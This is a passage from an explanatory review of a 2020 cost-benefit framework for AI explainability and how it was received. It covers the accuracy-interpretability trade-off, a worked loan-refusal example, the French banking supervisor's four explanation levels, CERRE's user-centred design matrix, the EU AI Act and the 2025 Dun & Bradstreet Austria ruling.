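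Researchers disagree about whether making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. Beaudouin and colleagues think this trade-off exists largely because developers built most algorithms for accuracy alone, and they expect it to ease as hybrid designs improve. Rudin, whose 2018 paper they do not cite, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income and debts, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. They can even become more accurate, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Rudin's team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data, and its most accurate models were simple ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with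 images, but argues that some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

Later benchmarks mostly support Rudin for data in tables. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalized additive models, which add up a separate, visible effect for each feature, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a predictor that gives each case its own linear formula. The predictor trailed a leading black box by 1.1 percentage points over 386 evaluations. However, a black box still helps to fit the formula, and the formula does not explain that step.

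Choosing a model still takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). For classification tasks, such as loan decisions, they found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict the best method from the data. Methods designed to produce especially compact models also took much longer to train. A bank may therefore preserve accuracy by spending more on design.

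Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured the other side of the trade-off, whether people understand interpretable models better. They trained models on two public datasets, one to predict which Portuguese students would fail and one to predict which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first task and 168 who worked in property for the second. Each participant saw one black box, with or without a SHAP explanation, and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the model's most important feature.

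The researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many participants who saw a decision tree picked the feature at its root, even when another feature mattered more. In reply to advocates of interpretable models, *No silver bullet* makes the related argument that these models have no rigorous definition and need explanations of their own.

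In both cases, the best black box was only one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model (89% to 88%). For the houses, the gap was wider on another measure. Tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the researchers checked what share of the top quarter in each model's ranking really were above the price threshold. The best black box scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. But the black box shown to participants was a random forest that also scored 78%, so the study did not test whether people understood the one that scored 85%.

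Money laundering detection resembles the housing case because investigators can follow up only a limited number of alerts. Two models could have almost the same overall accuracy, yet one could put many more real cases at the top of a bank's list. None of these benchmarks measured that difference for bank transfers, so they do not refute the paper's example, but given their results, a bank should have to show the gap on its own data.

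A bank could also keep its best model and add a separate explainer. Kaul (2022), in *3Es for AI*, notes that Doshi-Velez and colleagues favoured this separation because it leaves the original model's accuracy intact. However, the explainer may not faithfully represent how the model reaches its decisions.

### Benefits and the sliding scale

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" asks the assessor to define the benefits precisely for each system, rate their importance and compare them with the matching costs. It does not try to put a price on the benefits. Some are operational, such as a more robust system. Others belong to individuals, such as the ability to challenge a decision, or to citizens collectively, such as knowing that the government uses an algorithm.

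Generally, the more harm a system can do, the more an explanation is worth and the more cost it can justify. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" follows the European Commission's expert group on AI in treating this as a sliding scale. An autonomous car, which can kill, is near the top, and a Netflix recommendation is near the bottom. But high stakes do not justify every cost. The operator of an AI diagnostic tool still has to decide how much patient data to log and how long to keep it, because longer storage increases the privacy risk.

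### A loan refusal in numbers

The ideal explanation, according to the paper, is the one that maximises net social welfare. If *B*(*e*) is the total benefit of an explanation *e* to everyone affected and *C*(*e*) its total cost, the assessor should choose the *e* with the largest *B*(*e*) − *C*(*e*). The scores in the following example are invented. A bank has refused a loan and can explain the refusal at three levels:

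| Level | What the applicant receives | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A notice that a credit score decided the case, with a general description of the score | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | The principal reasons in her case, and a change that would have led to approval | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Full | The weight of every factor, and a complete log | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Benefits exceed costs at all three levels, so all three pass the test in the paper's abstract, but net benefit is highest at the medium level. Moving from light to medium adds 5 points of benefit and 3 of cost, while moving from medium to full adds 2 points of benefit and 5 of cost.

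An assessor will rarely have such numbers, and "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" suggests scoring costs as low, medium or high. Suppose low means up to 3 points, medium 4 to 8, and high 9 or more. The light explanation then has a medium benefit and a low cost, and the medium explanation has a high benefit and a medium cost. In both cases the benefit is one grade above the cost, so the labels do not settle the choice. The full explanation scores high on both and no longer appears to pass even the easier test. If the assessor counts 4 points as low instead, the medium explanation has a high benefit and a low cost and is clearly the best choice, although nothing about the loan has changed. The paper also gives no rule for combining the seven cost scores into one.

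The law may rule out some options before the calculation begins. Under Regulation B, an American bank has to give the principal reasons, so the light notice is not enough and the medium explanation remains the best choice. If the lender were a French public body that had to disclose parameters and their weights, only the full explanation would qualify, with a net benefit of 2 instead of 5. The lender could not use the calculation to justify giving the applicant less than the law requires, although a legislator might use the same figures to argue for a different minimum.

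This also shows a problem with the order of steps in *A methodology for assessing regulatory options*, where the constraints come last. An assessor who first selected the best two options would keep medium and light and discard the only lawful one. The French rule would then eliminate both remaining options. The assessor should apply the legal minimum before selecting options.

### Objections to the calculation

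Adding up benefits and costs can be unfair to individuals. A small saving on each of a million customers may outweigh a serious loss to ten people who cannot contest a wrongful refusal, yet a right is supposed to protect those ten even when it is expensive. One reply is that European courts weigh rights too. They apply a proportionality test, which requires a measure to be necessary for a legitimate aim and the least intrusive one available. The Court of Justice applied this test when it considered whether a web host had to pay for technology to block copyright infringement, since the expense interfered with the host's freedom to conduct a business. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" also expects high stakes to justify high costs in most cases, so serious rights would seldom be outweighed.

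That reply only partly answers the objection, because the least intrusive measure that achieves an aim need not be the one with the highest net benefit. Maxwell's constraints are a better answer, because an option that violates one is excluded whatever its score. Beaudouin and colleagues use the regulatory context to assess needs and benefits, but do not say that it rules out options.

A second difficulty is that much of the information about costs comes from the firms that would have to pay them. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" reports, from work by the UK's data protection regulator, that cost and resources are the main reason given for not providing explanations. A firm that profits from secrecy has a motive to exaggerate, and banking groups helped fund the paper, which uses banks as its main example of lost accuracy. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a regulator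 stress-test the operator's assessment, but only for risky systems. In those cases, the regulator could compare firms with one another. If one bank provides explanations at a cost that its competitors call prohibitive, the regulator could ask them to justify that claim.

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" does not work through the full cost-benefit calculation for any single system. It discusses what a driver and an accident investigator need to know about a car's mistake, but does not compare the cost of different logs. In the money-laundering example, it describes what a better model could gain, but does not weigh this against what an explanation would be worth to a customer whom the bank wrongly reports. The paper describes its list of costs as only a first step and notes that many of them are difficult to quantify. But without a completed example, it is hard to know whether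 two competent assessors would choose the same explanation for the same system.

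## Reception and later tests, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, three months after Beaudouin and colleagues deposited their paper, the French banking and insurance regulator, the ACPR, published the kind of worked examples the paper lacked. It invited public comment on a scale of four explanation levels. The ACPR had been studying AI with a small number of financial firms since March 2019.

### The ACPR's four levels

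*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) defines each level of explanation by the question it answers and suggests who should receive it.

| Level | Question | Means | Examples of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | An information sheet, or observation of its results | A customer offered an insurance payout; an analyst reviewing alerts about assets to freeze |
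| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplified reasons, possibly with counterfactuals | A customer requesting an insurance quote online |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Explanation tools such as those in the framework's second step, and analysis of the model's structure | An auditor of the payout or asset-freezing system |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Line-by-line review of the code, with the data and the model | The team validating a model of an insurer's or bank's solvency |

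The levels describe explanations rather than models, so the same decision tree can have a level-4 explanation that sets out every branch or a level-1 explanation that gives only the model type and its inputs.

The level depends on who receives the explanation and what risk arises when AI replaces a process that people controlled. These factors are close to audience and impact in the Télécom Paris framework, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Dupont and colleagues do not list the paper in their bibliography, and their work began a year before it appeared. They also leave out its economics. Although they balance explainability against a model's performance, a bank that uses their scale looks up a level instead of calculating one. Two banks with the same system would therefore probably start from the same level, which is not guaranteed under the 2020 framework.

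In August 2020, Astrid Bertrand's *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability*, from Télécom Paris, called the regulator's approach "similar" to the paper's. Bertrand, the doctoral student who later ran the life-insurance experiment, objected that the ACPR underestimated what people affected by an algorithm need to know and gave no guidance on storing decision logs. She also pointed out that other regulators, such as the French data protection authority, might need explanations to check for discrimination.

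Her commentary makes the scale look less favourable to consumers than it is. She writes that level 1 is enough for them and that auditors would typically need level 4, but in the ACPR's examples, a customer requesting a quote gets level 2 and auditors get level 3. The objection still applies to the customer offered a payout, who might well want to know how the insurer arrived at the sum.

Maxwell (2020) identified five legal trends in *Le concept d'explicabilité pour la société*, the slides for a talk at an ACPR event on 9 November. Four came from material the paper had covered: explanations useful to the recipient, decisions that people can replicate, warning notices, and audits for discrimination. The fifth was that an explanation should make the human decision-maker more intelligent. Maxwell took it from *La Quadrature du Net*, a surveillance ruling that the EU's Court of Justice had given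 a month earlier. The ruling requires a person to re-examine an algorithm's recommendation if it has consequences for someone.

The slides list both the paper and the ACPR document as references. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020), the supervisor's analysis of the consultation, published in December, also links them. Its bibliography contains works that respondents had cited, including the workshop version by Beaudouin and colleagues. So the framework had reached the ACPR by the end of 2020, but neither document shows that it changed the four levels.

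The 26 written responses came from banks, technology suppliers, consultants, trade associations and research institutes. Respondents broadly accepted the scale, but many had trouble separating level 2 from level 3 and thought level 4 was closer to an audit trail than an explanation. One wanted consumers to receive level 2 or 3 by default, which supports Bertrand's objection. Another thought analysts reviewing asset-freezing alerts needed local explanations, which would put them at level 3 instead of 1.

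Several respondents also wanted the choice of level to depend partly on how stable the explanation method is, because some methods give radically different explanations for two almost identical cases. Checking for stability would be close to the test that the framework's second step lacks. Respondents commonly used LIME and SHAP, though several doubted that LIME was reliable except on trivial models. None used a method that trains a model to explain itself, one of the forms of explainability by design that the Télécom Paris authors had put their hopes in.

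The respondents disagreed about trade secrets. Some thought counterfactuals conflicted with their practice of withholding the data behind a credit score to stop applicants from falsifying their answers. Another thought counterfactuals could protect secrets, since they reveal only part of how a model works.

One respondent made an economic argument similar to the paper's. The respondent argued that much of the benefit of detecting money laundering goes to society and not to the bank, so the regulator should compare AI's economic and social benefits with those of existing systems. In the respondent's view, the regulator should encourage banks to adopt AI if it had a clear advantage and stay neutral if the gains were modest. Beaudouin and colleagues had left out a baseline of this kind. Dupont stresses that such suggestions reflect the market's views and not the ACPR's.

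### Citations and readers

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat all seven costs and credit them to the Télécom Paris paper. Their preprint surveys 58 papers, mostly reviews of the field, and sorts the open problems into 39 topics. One topic is the economics of explanation, which they found in only one of the 58 papers, a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada.

Saeed and Omlin describe economic research on explanation as "sparse" but essential. That judgement comes from Adadi and Berrada, who made it two years before the Télécom Paris paper, so it does not show whether researchers ignored the paper or built on it. They list the costs of explanation without measuring any of them, and cite Doshi-Velez and colleagues for the rule that benefits should outweigh costs.

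The long version by Beaudouin and colleagues had a modest readership, with 1,310 views and 1,849 downloads recorded on the HAL archive by October 2024. These figures exclude readers who used other archives and don't show whether anyone applied the method. Some of the attention came from the group's own efforts, such as *Identifying the ‘right’ level of explainability*, a set of slides by Maxwell and Bertrand for an event of the French AI association AFIA.

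### From net benefit to "meaningful" explanations

Maxwell returned to the question in July 2023 with Bruno Dumas, a specialist in human-computer interaction at the University of Namur. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, which they wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, cites the 2020 paper. It keeps that paper's distinction between global and local explanations, its idea that explanations have costs as well as benefits, and its contrast between a serious accident and a Netflix recommendation.

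Four CERRE members gave the project support or input: the media regulators ARCOM in France and Ofcom in Britain, the French mapping institute IGN, and Uber. They were not responsible for its contents. Maxwell sits on ARCOM's scientific advisory board. Uber had an interest in a proposed directive on platform workers, one of the laws under discussion.

The starting point is different from that of 2020. Instead of listing costs, Maxwell and his co-author went through the EU and French rules on explanation and asked what each was for. They found five purposes:

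- contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision;
- empowerment, which means that people and businesses know enough to adapt to a system or choose how to use it;
- control over the system's performance;
- evaluation of individual results;
- transparency of public administration.

They also distinguish four audiences: data scientists, the people who operate the system, the people it affects, and regulators, judges or auditors. An explanation may serve one of four operational contexts: designing and testing a system, supervising it while it runs, checking each result before acting on it, or supporting a later challenge or investigation. In the 2020 example of a car that fails to detect a cyclist, the driver is supervising a running system, and the accident investigator uses the explanation afterwards.

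The designer fills in a matrix with purposes as columns and audiences as rows, marking where an explanation is needed and whether it should be global or local. One example is a social network that uses AI to detect terrorist content. The employee who reviews its alerts needs a local explanation to evaluate each one. A user needs a global explanation to know in advance what the system is likely to remove, and both kinds of explanation to contest a removal.

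The designer then tests an explanation for each marked cell on the people it is meant for, who try to complete set tasks with a prototype, fill in questionnaires and give interviews. Four or five participants are sometimes enough, but some cases may need hundreds. CERRE recommends that companies document the options they rejected, and that regulators take account of the tests rather than rely on their own impression of an explanation. Courts and regulators would still decide whether the explanation satisfies the law.

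This gives two assessors who disagree about an explanation a way to settle at least part of their dispute. But the matrix leaves out costs, so it can show that an explanation works but not whether it is worth providing. User tests also cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, so a designer would have to test for that separately.

CERRE also describes *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Court of Justice ruling on screening air passengers for terrorism. The Court required predetermined criteria and excluded machine learning that changes its own assessment process. Officers need to understand why the system raised an alert so they can catch errors, and passengers need the reasons so they can challenge it in court. Maxwell and his co-author warn that such requirements could make governments and companies give up accuracy, particularly in detecting fraud and other crimes.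 The 2020 paper weighed lost accuracy against the benefits of explanation, but the ruling leaves little room for that because it makes an understandable system a condition of use.

### Tests with customers and supervisors

The 2020 paper assumed that explanations generally help the people who receive them. The group's own later research weakened that assumption. CERRE reports that in the life-insurance experiment, which Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell published in 2023, people who received explanations made more bad decisions than those who did not. (CERRE's sentence mistakenly describes both groups as having received explanations, but its conclusion about excessive trust makes the meaning clear.) Carnot TSN later made the milder claim that the explanations did not help people notice bad advice.

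On either account, an assessor cannot tell from the stakes of a decision how much an explanation will help. Choosing life insurance matters a great deal to customers, yet the explanations brought little benefit or did harm. User trust, one of the measures CERRE lists for testing explanations, is also an unreliable sign of success because it can rise when the advice is wrong. A useful test has to include bad recommendations and count how many people reject them. Bertrand has suggested explanations that prompt users to question a recommendation, and CERRE mentions some that give reasons not to rely on it.

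Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024), in *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, held workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals, using scenarios about anti-money-laundering AI. They combined the discussions with an analysis of the legal requirements to identify the obligations that conflict with opaque AI and seven needs that supervisors have when a bank justifies its model.

They treat explanations as possible evidence for such a justification. A bank may be able to explain how its model produced an alert and still fail to show that using the model meets the bank's legal obligations. An explanation that is easy to read but unreliable has little value for this audience. Workshops with 19 people can reveal such needs, but cannot measure how much supervision improves when a bank meets them.

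*Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, calls explainability essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust, but notes that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain.

### The AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act required detailed documentation of high-risk systems, a form of global explanation. It did not expressly mention local explanation, although people overseeing a system would often need it to interpret a result correctly. CERRE called this omission unfortunate and asked that providers include local explanation in their risk management, with guidelines from the Commission.

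Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions. CERRE's report is unlikely to be the reason for this right, since the European Parliament had voted for one in June 2023, a month before the report came out. Article 86 also places the duty on the organisation that uses the system, not on its provider.

The main duties leave different amounts of room for the case-by-case choice that the 2020 paper recommends:

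| Duty for high-risk systems | What the Act requires | Room for weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and providers and users keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The period depends on the system's purpose and on other law, especially data protection, but cost alone does not justify keeping no logs |
| Information for users of the system | Instructions cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output | Considerable, since the information has to let the organisation interpret and use the output properly |
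| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | Considerable, since oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context |
| Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Some room over form and detail, but no general exception for explanations that cost too much |

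The legislators have thus already done part of the weighing for operators. Credit scoring of individuals is on the list of high-risk uses, but that entry exempts the detection of financial fraud. Operators must usually provide an explanation for the listed uses, though they can choose how. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

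Under the Act's 2024 text, the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The new dates would be 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even under the original date, operators would have had only a few months of practice by the end of 2026, too little to show how they use the discretion the Act gives them.

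### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice largely settled the dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the customer had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held in case C-203/22 that "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from that person's data. Wachter and colleagues had denied that the GDPR gives a right to this kind of local explanation, while Selbst and Powles had argued that it does.

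The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the process does not meet the duty. It may be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

The ruling would narrow the choice in the earlier example of a refused loan. The light notice, which gives only a general description of the credit score, would not be enough. The full version, with every weight and a complete log, might also fail if the applicant could not understand it. The medium version, which gives the principal reasons and a change that would have led to approval, is the most likely to satisfy the Court. It also had the highest net benefit, but the Court would choose it because the applicant can use it, not because it costs less.

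Trade secrets must be weighed against a person's right to information, but the Court rejected a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access if disclosure would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the rights and interests in the individual case. Under the 2020 framework, the operator of a less risky system would weigh the loss of secrets without outside review. After the ruling, a company can still make that assessment, but it cannot rely on it to refuse a customer's request.
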